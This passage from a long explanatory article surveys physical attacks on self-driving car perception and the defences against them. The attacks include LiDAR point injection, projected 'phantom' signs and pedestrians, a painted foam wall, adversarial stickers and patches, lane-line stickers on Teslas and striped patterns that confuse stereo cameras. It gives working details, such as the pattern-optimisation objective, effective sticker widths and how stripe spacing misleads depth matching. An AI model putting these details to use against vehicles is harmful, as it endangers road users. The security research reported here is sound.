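The check works well against a false car made of 60 or 200 points, because most of the laser pulses still pass through it and hit the road behind. But an attacker who can create thousands of points may overwrite every measurement in that direction. This would also remove the points behind the false car and give it a convincing shadow. Sato and colleagues make a similar objection to defences that assume a weak attacker, though they could draw such complete shapes only on the VLP-16. The reflective sheet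 is also a problem for the check because it creates a shadow without any object. Kobayashi and colleagues propose a separate defence, BBValidator, which stopped all their attacks and kept detection accuracy high.

*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) instead proposes looking for shadows with no detected object in front of them, which can reveal a real object that the detector has missed. This should be less useful against flooding, which fills the area with random points and leaves no clean shadow.

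Those random points are easy to recognise because they look like static and rarely occur in normal driving. Sato and colleagues suggest that a car should check for them and slow down when it finds them. This would be much safer than driving on towards a hidden pedestrian, but it would let an attacker hold up traffic at will. Cameras and radar could help the car keep driving, although attackers can spoof radar distances too. According to the survey *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), hiding an object from the LiDAR can lead to a collision if the car relies mainly on LiDAR when it combines data from its sensors.

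## Flat pictures taken for solid objects

Software has to infer distance from a camera's picture, so an ordinary flat image can mislead it. A car can brake on an empty road because of a picture of a pedestrian, or fail to detect a wall covered by a picture of open road.

### Why one camera cannot tell size from distance

If an object of height H stands at distance Z from a lens of focal length f, its height in the camera's picture is

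h = f·H/Z

Only the ratio of height to distance, H/Z, affects the result. A person 1.7 metres tall at 17 metres has a ratio of 0.1, and so does a picture of a person 0.85 metres tall at 8.5 metres. *bAdvertisement* (2022), a study of road signs hidden in printed advertisements, describes a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. The moon is about 3,500 kilometres wide and 384,000 kilometres away, so it looks as big as a 30-centimetre traffic light 33 metres away.

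The position of an object's feet gives some indication of its distance. If the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road, the small picture matches the distant person exactly only if its lower edge is 0.7 metres above the ground. It could be at that height on a poster or the back of a van, but a cardboard figure standing on the road would touch the ground visibly closer to the car.

Movement helps more. As a car approaches at speed v, the image grows at the rate f·H·v/Z². Dividing the image's height by this rate gives

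h / (rate of growth) = Z/v

The unknown height H cancels out, so software that compares successive pictures and knows the car's speed can calculate the distance. In the example, a car travelling at 10 metres a second gets 5 metres closer in half a second, and in that time the real person's image grows by 42% and the flat picture's by 143%. The ambiguity is therefore complete only when the software has a single picture from a single camera. A stereo camera can also measure distance, although lights and repeated stripes can mislead it.

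### What people notice and detectors miss

People rarely confuse a picture with a person, because they have several cues. Their two eyes get slightly different views of nearby things. When they move, near objects shift against the background more than distant ones do, an effect called parallax. Texture can reveal a projection, as when bricks show through a face. Lighting can too, since a projected figure glows at night and casts no shadow. Drivers also know that stop signs stand at junctions, not in the corner of an advertisement.

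A detector that examines one picture at a time cannot use parallax. It could learn the other cues, but only if its training examples made them useful. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) blame training for detectors' failure to tell pictures from solid objects. Developers train detectors on real pedestrians and signs, so the detectors learn to match outlines, edges and colours, all of which a good picture has.

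Some systems use even less information. In the *bAdvertisement* experiments, the Mobileye 630 PRO, a device that alerts drivers to hazards and speed limits, ignored a sign's colour and surroundings. In another example from the study, a Tesla read a Burger King sign as a stop sign.

### Projected pedestrians and a stop sign in an advertisement

Nassi's group, based mainly at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, calls these pictures phantoms. The group tested them on the Mobileye device and on a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot computer, HW2.5 and HW3.

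In one test, the researchers projected a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of the HW2.5 Tesla. The car detected a person and braked from 18 miles an hour (29 km/h) to 14 (23 km/h). A WIRED article reproduced in Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* describes the car as stopping for a phantom pedestrian, but the published speeds show only that it slowed down. Paganini (2020), in a news article also called *Phantom of the ADAS*, reproduces the group's account of projected lane lines leading the Tesla across the yellow line into the oncoming lane. The Mobileye device, which did not steer or brake in these tests, gave the driver false speed limits when the group projected road signs.

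Daylight washes out a projection, but a bright screen also works by day. It can also show a phantom so briefly that a driver might miss it. To test how brief a phantom the systems could detect, the group projected a stop sign onto a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla, for between a single video frame and a full second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 0.416 seconds. The Mobileye device needed only about 0.125 seconds.

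The security company Kaspersky explains that camera systems in cars have a minimum reaction time so that they do not respond to dirt on the lens. A longer minimum would keep the car from reacting to the briefest phantom images, but it would also delay the car's reaction to real signs. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 2 metres in 0.125 seconds and 7 metres in 0.416 seconds.

The group then put a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement. *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes playing the advertisement on a 42-inch television on a campus road as the HW3 Tesla approached on Autopilot. The car identified the sign and stopped, even though the sign was much smaller than a real one. It appeared in the upper left corner of the screen, and a widescreen television of that size is about 52 centimetres high.

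Whether a driver notices the sign depends on where the driver is looking. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told WIRED that the driver would not notice it at all, but half a second is long enough to recognise a stop sign. In the experiments on altered photographs described earlier, people could identify many pictures shown for less than a tenth of a second. The group therefore wrote a program to find the parts of an advertisement that viewers are least likely to look at.

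An attacker who puts a sign in a printed advertisement does not need to break into a screen, but the sign is visible all the time. In *bAdvertisement*, the attacker adds the sign at the printing house and never has to visit the road. The poster remains as evidence, while a hacked screen goes back to showing its normal advertisement.

### Is stopping for a phantom the safe choice?

The group reported its findings to both companies in 2019. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, the researchers said Mobileye had replied that there was no vulnerability and that its system "saw an image of a street sign, and this is good enough". Tesla declined to comment because an early test had used an experimental stop-sign function that the group had switched on by modifying the car. The researchers left that test out of their first paper and said the modification had not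 affected the braking or the lane change. In 2020 Tesla told them that Autopilot was only for attentive drivers who were ready to take over.

The Model X braked for the projection even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a solid body there. Paganini quotes the researchers' explanation that Tesla probably follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which a car should brake for anything that might be a pedestrian. People often mistake this guess for a third reply from Tesla.

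Such a policy would be reasonable for pedestrians. Suppose that hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, and that p is the probability that the person is real. The car should then brake whenever

1,000·p > 1 − p

which means whenever p is above about 0.1%. Even a camera that the radar contradicts will often be more reliable than that. Nassi made a similar point to WIRED, saying that a car that ignored everything its other sensors could not confirm would probably have some accidents.

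But needless braking can do serious harm. On an empty street it delays the car by a few seconds, but on a motorway with a lorry close behind it could kill someone, and an attacker can choose the motorway. If hitting a person is only ten times as harmful as braking for nothing, the threshold for braking rises from 0.1% to about 9%. The argument for braking when in doubt is also weaker for road signs. Real stop signs do not stand beside motorways, so a car could ignore one there with very little risk.

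Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, told WIRED that these attacks would not work on most truly autonomous cars, because a LiDAR measures distance and is unaffected by what a billboard shows. His argument is convincing for a pedestrian projected onto the road, where a LiDAR would detect only flat tarmac, but less so for a stop sign on a screen, because a real sign is also flat and a LiDAR cannot read either one. Nassi's group did not test cars with LiDAR.

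### Whether the sensor is at fault

Mobileye had a point, because the camera records such a picture correctly and the mistake first appears in the detector. Nassi and colleagues also say that phantoms are not bugs, but they conclude that the detector is fundamentally flawed because nobody trained it to tell real objects from fake ones.

By a strict definition, then, this attack targets the software's inference, not the sensor. For the projected pedestrian, though, the choice of sensor is part of the problem. The software has to infer whether the figure is solid only because a camera does not measure depth. *Ghost Attack* (2026), which uses optical illusions to fool face recognition, calls this a "depth-collapsed" flaw and finds the same weakness in driver-assistance systems. The stop sign in the advertisement is more clearly a failure of inference. Measuring the exact distance to the screen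 would reveal that the sign is too small, but the software would still need information about the normal size and location of stop signs.

### Checking light, surface, context and depth

The group's proposed defence, GhostBusters, gives the detector some of the judgement it lacks, using only the camera. Whenever the detector finds a road sign, four small neural networks each examine a different property:

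- The light network checks brightness, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- The surface network looks for bricks, leaves or other textures showing through the sign.
- The context network sees the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The depth network examines how parts of the picture move between frames, which is a form of parallax.

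A fifth network combines their outputs. The group trained the system on dashboard footage of real signs at night and of phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. It detected 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs, compared with 97.6% detected by a single network trained for the same task. The checks took about a thousandth of a second per sign, which is fast enough for a moving car.

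The group could adjust the system's threshold until there were no false alarms, so their absence is limited evidence that the system is reliable. The test set also had only 5,108 images, including the phantoms. Even if all of them had been real signs, a system that wrongly rejects one real sign in 1,700 would have had about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. That error rate could be too high, because each false alarm means ignoring a real stop sign.

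The depth check also works better on pedestrians than on signs, because a real person is not flat like a projection, but a real sign is. A printed advertisement should pass the light check as well, since paper reflects light as a sign does. Only the surface and context checks would then be left to detect it, and the Mobileye device did not use context.

### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, tested the opposite mistake. His video shows a Tesla Model Y driving into a polystyrene wall painted to look like the road behind it. Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* gives the car's speed as 40 miles an hour (64 km/h). A Lexus with a Luminar LiDAR stopped in front of the wall.

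A painting like this looks right from only one position. Real hills on the horizon hardly seem to grow as a car approaches, but painted hills appear to double in size each time the distance to the wall halves. The Tesla's cameras therefore recorded evidence of the wall, but the car's software either missed it or did not act on it.

The fake road wall was the last of six tests with a child-sized dummy. According to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot drives into Wile E Coyote fake road wall* (2025), the Tesla stopped when the dummy stood in the road, when it moved into the road, and when bright lights shone at the car. It failed to stop in fog, in heavy rain and at the wall. The fog and rain were much heavier than drivers usually meet, but still more realistic than the wall.

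Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, rather than Full Self-Driving, although the video was titled "Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?" Rober did say in the first line that the car was on Autopilot, as Electrek's *Everyone’s missing the point of the Tesla Vision vs. LiDAR* points out. Critics also noted that Luminar had supplied the other car and promoted the video.

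Others noticed that the video combined several takes. Tesla North's *Busted* (2025) describes one take in which Rober switched on Autopilot at 39 miles an hour and another in which he switched it on at 42, closer to the wall. The unedited footage shows Autopilot switching itself off 17 frames before the impact. Rober said he had not touched the pedals, and Electrek reports that Autopilot is known to switch off about a second before an unavoidable crash.

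The switch-off probably does not explain the crash. Even at 24 frames a second, 17 frames last only 0.7 seconds, during which the car travelled less than 13 metres. It needed more than 20 metres to brake, so it should already have been braking hard when Autopilot switched off. A more serious objection is that Autopilot was switched on late, which gave the software less time to detect the wall.

Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the wall test later that month with Full Self-Driving on. Dnistran (2025) reports in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* that a Model Y with the older HW3 computer never stopped by itself, so Paul had to brake by hand each time. A Cybertruck with the newer HW4 computer and cameras stopped by itself every time. The Model Y's failures answer the main objection to Rober's test, which was that he had not used Full Self-Driving.

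*Ghost Attack* argues that sharper sensors are easier to fool with a good fake, because they capture more of its detail. The Cybertruck is an imperfect counterexample, because it had a faster computer and newer software than the Model Y as well as better cameras, and nobody tested these differences separately.

A single filmed crash proves that a system can fail, but not how often. A few successful runs don't establish the failure rate either. A car that hits the wall 45% of the time would still stop every time in about one in 20 five-run tests. If a presenter films several takes and shows only the most dramatic one, viewers learn even less about the failure rate. Staged tests can also end up in accident statistics. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), an entry in a database of harm from AI, classes Rober's video as an incident, although the crash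 damaged only a polystyrene wall.

Both wall tests are now out of date. The Cybertruck ran version 13 of Full Self-Driving, and by August 2026 Tesla had reached version 14.3.7. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports a driver's account of the new version failing to stop at an active railway crossing. In November, *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) reported on a study in which Full Self-Driving misidentified road signs. Neither case involved a phantom, and there seems to be no published repeat of the 2020 experiments on this software. Tesla has removed radar from its cars since those experiments, so a new test would show what the cameras and software do without it.

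## Dots, stickers and stripes that mean nothing to people

Some patterns that mean nothing to people can fool a detector, such as a patch of coloured swirls, a few stickers on the road, or plain black and white stripes. They differ from a picture of a pedestrian on a billboard, which fools a detector because it looks like a pedestrian. People see these patterns but have no reason to expect a car to react to them.

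Some patterns work because an attacker has used a computer to search for one that makes a particular neural network give a wrong answer. Others work because the system accepts such weak evidence that a simple mark is enough. For example, a lane-keeping system that has learned to recognise worn paint may also mistake a thin white sticker for a line.

### Computing a pattern that works from many viewpoints

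The search for altered image files described earlier changes every pixel of one picture. An attacker on the street cannot do that, and does not know exactly where the camera will be. The usual solution is to look for the pattern p that gives the highest value of

E[ log P(y | A(p, x, t)) ]

Here x is a photograph of a scene, and t is a set of viewing conditions, such as the angle, distance and lighting. A(p, x, t) is the picture of that scene with the pattern p placed in it under those conditions. P is the probability that the network gives that picture the label y, the wrong label the attacker wants. E is the average over many randomly chosen scenes and conditions. An attacker who wants to hide an object instead looks for the pattern that most reduces the detector's confidence that the object is there.

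The logarithm penalises patterns that fail badly from some viewpoints. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from straight ahead but only 0.01 from three other angles, and another gives it 0.6 from all four. The average logarithms are about −3.5 and −0.5, so the search selects the second pattern.

With white-box access, a program can calculate how each colour in the pattern affects the result and repeatedly adjust the colours to bring the result closer to what the attacker wants. In a black-box attack, the program has to try many patterns and keep improving the best ones.

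Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a black-box search on a Tesla Model S 75, whose automatic wipers used a camera and a neural network to detect rain. The Chinese company's researchers fed altered pictures into the car's own software and raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, although people could hardly see the changes. The wipers started moving very fast.

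Fooling the camera itself was harder because nobody can change every pixel of a real view. The researchers put a television in front of the camera and ran the search on what the car recorded. Random black and white specks barely raised the score, probably because the camera could not resolve them. A blotchy pattern, like the texture of stone or water, had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

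### From static to stop signs

In 2015 Anh Nguyen and others showed that a network could label images with almost complete confidence even when people saw nothing recognisable in them. They started with random images, repeatedly changed them, and kept the ones that raised the network's confidence. One result looked like television static, and the network labelled it a lion. After 20,000 rounds, the method had produced static that reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the network's 1,000 categories. Images with repeated shapes and stripes worked for many more.

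Those images existed only as files. In 2017 Tom Brown and others printed a round, colourful patch designed to make a network classify images as a toaster. The network first identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. With the patch beside the banana, it reported a toaster with 99% confidence. Brown's team had optimised the patch to work on average across many scenes and positions, so an attacker did not need to know what else would be in the picture.

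Kevin Eykholt and others put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in 2018. A neural network classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every photograph taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. A person drove the car, and the researchers cropped the pictures to the sign before giving them to the network, which they had trained themselves. MIT Technology Review therefore overstated the result when it later wrote that such stickers had tricked a self-driving car. Others have since tried sign attacks on commercial cars, with less success overall.

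In 2019 Juncheng Li and others attacked the camera instead of the object by covering the lens with a mostly transparent sticker carrying a few faint dots. The dots were too close to the lens to be in focus, so each one became a soft blur in the picture. The network gave the label the attackers wanted 49.6% of the time. The dots stay in the same place in the picture however the object moves, so the attack depends less on the object's distance than a sticker on a sign does. But the attacker has to touch the camera, as with the tape attack on LiDARs and cameras described earlier.

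### Why patterns stop working with distance and angle

A pattern can affect the network only if the camera records it. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a square one centimetre wide appears two pixels wide at a distance of 5 metres, but only half a pixel wide at 20 metres, where its colour blends with the colours around it. Turning the surface 60 degrees away from the camera halves the pattern's apparent width. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, and sunlight and shadow change the colours they do print.

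Fine details tend to fail outdoors, so patterns made for real objects usually have large blotches. Designing a pattern to work on average across many conditions helps a good deal. In work published in 2018, Anish Athalye and others used this method to design a 3D-printed turtle that a network labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints. But a pattern that has to work everywhere is harder to find, and usually has to be larger or more conspicuous.

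A success rate measured at one distance is also weak evidence that an attack will work throughout a car's approach. The infrared spot, for example, fooled a detector only at six metres.

### A car wrapped against number-plate cameras

An attacker who can't examine the target's network can compute a pattern that fools a different network and hope that it also fools the target. This sometimes works because networks trained on similar pictures rely on similar features. The attacker can improve the odds by optimizing the pattern's average effect over several networks and viewpoints, but a pattern that works for all of them is harder to find.

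Bill Swearingen, founder of the security company SIXCYBER, has a project called noRecognition, which uses a program that learns by trial and error to produce patterns that detectors fail to recognise. In August 2026 Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media tested one of the patterns by covering a 2009 Toyota Yaris in it and driving the car past a Flock camera at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. Many US police forces use Flock's number-plate readers, which also record a vehicle's make, colour and other visible details.

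The camera recorded the Toyota but did not classify it as a car, according to Swearingen's account in Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*. Carscoops noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

The video, which came out within weeks, showed a weaker effect. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%. It still detected the car when the whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to react only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view.

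It is unclear how much the pattern contributed, because windows are an obvious feature of a car and covering them in plain vinyl might also have lowered the camera's confidence. Carscoops does not mention a comparison with a car wrapped in a single colour, windows included.

TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports Swearingen's claim to have run about 31 million tests and beaten all 11 of the open-source detectors used in them. This does not mean that one pattern beat all 11. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that "beating a single model is a solved problem for me", and that the aim now was to find one pattern that works on many models at once. The claims also helped a Kickstarter campaign that Swearingen launched the same week to raise more than $40,000, against a goal of $5,000.

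The wrap means nothing to people, but it is so noticeable that a police officer could pick out the car at a glance. Carscoops contrasts it with a clear sticker, shown by the journalist Benn Jordan, that disrupts software that reads number plates but leaves the plates legible to people.

### Three small marks on a road

Tencent Keen Security Lab's best-known result needed very little searching, unlike the wiper attack. Its researchers had first made the Tesla miss a real lane line by sticking patches around it, but even their smallest version was conspicuous enough to alert a driver. They concluded that the car's lane recognition was hard to disable, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines.

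They then tested whether a system so good at recognising damaged lines would also detect lines that were not there. When they drew three tiny squares on a picture from the car's camera, the network detected a lane with high confidence.

For the road test, Tencent Keen Security Lab put small stickers on the ground at a junction, where the painted lines stopped. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and followed them to the left. Beyond the junction, it mistook the line that should have been on its left for its right-hand line and entered the oncoming lane.

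Tesla replied that changing the surroundings in this way was "not a realistic concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot* quotes the statement at length.

Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, investigated how faint such a mark could be. They had a program add marks to pictures from the car's camera and give each mark the score

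S = V_lane / V_mark

V_lane measures how strongly the car's software detected a false lane, and V_mark measures how visible the mark was in the picture, based on its size and brightness. A high score means a strong false lane from a faint mark. The search helped find the least visible marks, but the lab had already shown with three squares that an attack could work without it.

The most effective marks were long and narrow, between one and five centimetres wide. The attack was easier on clean ground. The highest score was 579 on a clean, bright surface and 108 on a dirty one, where a mark had to be brighter to stand out.

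The group then placed white stickers one centimetre wide on a real road. The car detected a false lane as it approached them from 15 metres away to 3 metres away. Turning the stickers by 15 or 30 degrees weakened the effect, but darkness did not. At a junction, the car swerved 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane at about 40 kilometres an hour and stayed there. Jing and colleagues reported this to Tesla, which confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour and again said that drivers must pay attention. The company did not mention a plan to fix the problem.

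The group calculated that the swerve took only 0.918 seconds, whereas drivers need 1.2 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. But 0.918 seconds is how long a car at this speed would take if it were already pointing 30 degrees to the side. A car driving straight would need a sideways acceleration of about 1.2 g to move 5.1 metres sideways in that time, which is more than ordinary tyres can normally provide. The real swerve must have taken longer, giving an attentive driver more time to react.

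The 2021 study also does not independently confirm the 2019 one, because several of its authors worked at the same lab and both studies used the same version of Autopilot, from early 2018. Tesla has since replaced that software, so neither result shows how a current Tesla would respond.

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) also computed a road pattern to attack the neural network in a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane, and they disguised the pattern as dirt. They report that the attack caused a collision every time in several scenarios, even with automatic emergency braking.

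Lane detectors can also make such mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *LanEvil* (2024) collects test scenes with "environmental illusions", such as shadows that a detector may confuse with lane lines.

### Why stripes confuse stereo cameras

Stereo camera software can also rely on weak evidence, because it often must choose between several matches that look almost equally good. The earlier formula for an object's distance, Z, can be written Z = f·B / disparity, where f is the focal length, B is the lens spacing and disparity is the object's shift in pixels between the two pictures. If f·B is 84, a disparity of 8.4 pixels means the object is 10 metres away.

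To find the disparity, a simple program takes a small piece of the left picture, slides it along the same row of the right picture, and chooses the position where the two look most alike. On most surfaces, one position fits much better than the others. But if the surface has repeating stripes, the piece fits again every time the pattern repeats, which here is every 4.2 pixels. A match one stripe off in one direction gives a disparity of 4.2 pixels, which makes the object appear to be 20 metres away. A match one stripe off in the other direction gives 12.6 pixels, or 6.7 metres.

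Small differences decide which match the program chooses. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, trace the problem to how the cameras sample the scene in pixels and how calibration aligns the two pictures. In the example above, sampling alone could favour a wrong match. Suppose the program compares only whole-pixel shifts and ignores a shift of zero, which would put the object infinitely far away. The true disparity of 8.4 is 0.4 pixels from the nearest whole number, but the false one of 4.2 is only 0.2 away. A shift of 4 fits the stripes better than a shift of 8, so the program chooses the wrong distance.

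The same pixel error also matters more for distant objects, because depth resolution gets worse with the square of the distance, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). With f·B at 84, an error of one pixel shifts an object's estimated position by about 1.2 metres at a distance of 10 metres and about 4.8 metres at 20. Placing the lenses further apart improves accuracy, but then more of the scene is visible to only one of them.

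### What the stripes did in tests

Bhupathiraju and colleagues showed that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to control the distance that a stereo system reports. They tested the following systems:

- two widely used matching programs, BM and SGBM;
- three neural networks that estimate distance, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch;
- SGM-DDC, a system that combines stereo pictures with LiDAR;
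- two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435.

On the ZED2, the patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. The neural networks had a similar weakness, although the patterns had not been computed against them.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving software framework. The attack also worked at up to 40 kilometres an hour in the driving simulator CARLA.

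A small patch of the pattern can be enough if it is in the right place. A projected pattern probably fades in daylight, as the projected pedestrians did, but an attacker could print the stripes instead.

Making a vehicle appear too close causes needless braking, which mainly endangers whoever is driving behind. Making it appear too far away could cause a crash, depending on how the car decides when to brake. As the car approaches, the disparity and the width of the stripes in the picture grow together, so if the match stays one stripe off, the vehicle continues to appear twice as far away as it is. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres a second towards a parked vehicle 10 metres away, so that they will collide in one second. The parked vehicle appears to be 20 metres away and approaching at 20 metres a second, which also gives one second. Software that calculates the closing speed from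 the stereo pictures would still get the right time, but software that divides the false distance by the car's own speed would get two seconds and brake too late.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the University of Florida that such errors can also happen without an attacker. Stripes on a fence, for example, could cause them.

Many repeated patterns are probably harmless. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a stereo network estimated the distance to a patch of plain repeated texture as 7.1 metres when it was 7 metres away. Adding regular gaps between the repeated parts made the attack work, even on a RealSense camera. The results are compatible if the effect depends strongly on the spacing. An attacker can choose spacing that causes errors, but a fence builder has no reason to. Nobody seems to have measured how often real fences or railings cause dangerous errors.

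### Whether computing the pattern helps

Other researchers have computed patterns specifically to fool stereo networks. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) designed a texture that covers a whole vehicle so that the attack works from different viewpoints.

A less detailed pattern can be more effective. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) compares a patch whose pixels a program adjusted individually with one made from general features that confuse stereo matching, such as repeated blocks, hollow shapes and sharp edges. For the second patch, a program searched only for the best combination of features.

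The researchers placed both patches 10 metres in front of a small unmanned vehicle, which carried two cameras at the height of those on a typical SUV. The vehicle drove to within 2 metres and recorded about 144 pairs of pictures per test. In low light, only the patch made from general features still worked. Dim light easily obscures small adjustments to individual pixels but preserves a regular pattern.

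General patterns are also more likely to work on networks they weren't designed for, because they exploit a difficulty common to all stereo matching. An attacker may therefore not need to know which network a car uses.

### Training networks to resist patterns

The most direct defence against computed patterns is adversarial training. A program repeatedly searches for patterns that fool the current version of the network, then trains the network on them with the correct labels. This takes a lot of computing power, and the network may remain vulnerable to patterns unlike those in its training.

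Jing and colleagues suggest adding pictures of false road marks to the training data of lane detectors. This could make the detectors less likely to recognize worn lines, which are much more common than attacks. For a similar reason, training on hard examples can improve detectors only slightly. LanEvil's training method, which uses such examples, improved detectors' performance by 3.76% in scenes with misleading light.

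Rampazzi's group argues against relying on more training examples to solve the stereo problem, because the ambiguity arises in the matching. Adding pictures of stripes does not help the network determine which of two equally good matches is correct.

### Detecting patches and doubtful matches

Another defence looks for a suspicious area in the picture, covers it, and runs the detector on the rest. This works best if the patch is brightly coloured and full of sharp detail, and if the object is still recognisable when partly covered. As explained earlier, a speed limit sign may become unreadable if part of it is hidden.

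In 2025 Junhao Zheng and others compared 11 defences against adversarial patches for object detectors. They found that natural-looking patches were hard to defend against mainly because the defences had been trained on too narrow a range of patches. Training on a new collection of 94 types of patch improved existing defences by 15.09% on a standard measure of detection accuracy. But attackers who knew about a defence could often get around it. They can add the defence's suspicion score to their objective as a penalty, which steers the search towards patterns that fool the detector without being flagged.

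Patch detection is also poorly suited to the road stickers and stripes, because a white strip on a road looks much like worn paint and striped surfaces are normal. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that leading defences did not stop their attack, so they developed a defence that uses the similarity scores the matching process already produces. An ordinary surface should have one clearly best match, while stripes have several with nearly the same score. When the software finds several such matches, it suppresses the doubtful distance. The group also modified the neural networks to respond differently to repeated patterns, and tested its approach in simulations and with a real vehicle.

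A car that rejects a false distance may still not know the true one. Stripes could still hide an obstacle if the car treats a surface of unknown distance as empty space, or make the car brake for no reason if it treats the surface as an obstacle. A second sensor could help the car find the true distance, but only if the software does not let the stereo camera outweigh it. The attack also affected the system that combined stereo with LiDAR.

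To guard against false lane lines, Jing and colleagues suggest that cars reject lines that are much narrower than real ones or that turn too sharply. The camera should often be able to measure the difference in width. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10-centimetre painted line 5 metres away is 20 pixels wide, and a 1-centimetre sticker is two pixels wide. An attacker could use a wider sticker, but a driver would be more likely to notice it.

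Tencent Keen Security Lab's suggestion applies to lines of any width. A car that recognised the oncoming lane could ignore any line leading into it, whether the line was a sticker, a shadow or paint left over from roadworks.

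## How a false reading becomes a wrong action, or fails to

An attack has component success when one part of a machine produces a wrong output, such as when a detector misses a stop sign in a single picture. It has system success only when the whole machine acts wrongly, such as when a car drives through the junction without stopping. Most experiments on sensor attacks measure component success.

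A false detection of a car has to pass through tracking, sensor fusion, prediction and planning before it can make the vehicle brake. Any of these steps can stop the error, and some can make it worse.

### How long a false reading has to last

Suppose an attack fools a detector in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent. The chance of fooling it in n frames in a row is pⁿ. With p = 0.8, the attack succeeds in ten frames in a row about 11% of the time, and with p = 0.99, about 90%. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second captures ten frames in only a third of a second.

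If one detection is enough to trigger an action, an attack that fails in most frames can still work. If the detector reports a false sign in only 20% of frames, it will report it at least once in ten frames about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Successive real frames show nearly the same scene from nearly the same distance and angle, so they are not independent, and an attack's failures come in clusters. An attack that fools every frame on four approaches out of five and none on the fifth also averages 80%, but it fools ten in a row on 80% of approaches. Another attack with the same average might fail at the same distance on every approach, so the car always reads the sign correctly there.

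The tracker also changes the result. In its simplest form, it corrects its estimate by a fixed share K of the difference between where it expected an object and where the detector found it:

new estimate = expected position + K · (measured position − expected position)

With K = 0.3, one detection that is a metre off moves the estimate by 30 centimetres, and correct detections soon undo the error. Five such detections in a row move it by 83 centimetres. Trackers also estimate speed, and a wrong speed can prolong an error. In 2020 Yunhan Jia and others made a tracker predict a false course by shifting an object's detected position for only a few frames.

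### What an error needs to get through

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and drew the path of each attack as a graph. The nodes are attacks, errors inside the system, and physical consequences such as a collision. Each link between them has a condition that the error must meet. The conditions depend mainly on these properties:

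- Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error. It is low if the attacker can only cause random noise.
- Continuity is how steadily the error lasts. It is low for a single frame, medium for several frames with gaps, and high for every frame.
- Distance is how far from the victim's car the false effect appears.

An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames has at most medium continuity. Medium continuity is enough to disturb a tracker, which may then fill the gaps and raise the continuity to high. Causing an error in the prediction program requires high continuity. Hard braking or a collision requires an error close to the car.

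A LiDAR phantom can cause hard braking in two ways. In the first, the phantom appears just ahead of the car, but spoofing an object within 5 metres is difficult against modern sensors. In the second, the phantom appears further away and moves towards the car's lane. The tracker estimates its course, the prediction program extends that course into the car's path, and the planner brakes. The second way avoids the hardest part of the spoofing, but the attacker has to keep the phantom moving consistently over many frames.

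Nearby objects are also a problem for other attacks, because they fill more of a camera's picture and return more laser points, which makes them harder to hide or imitate. Yet only a nearby object forces the car to react at once. Errors are also hard to sustain. In an earlier experiment that the survey cites, keeping a false prediction going for six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame.

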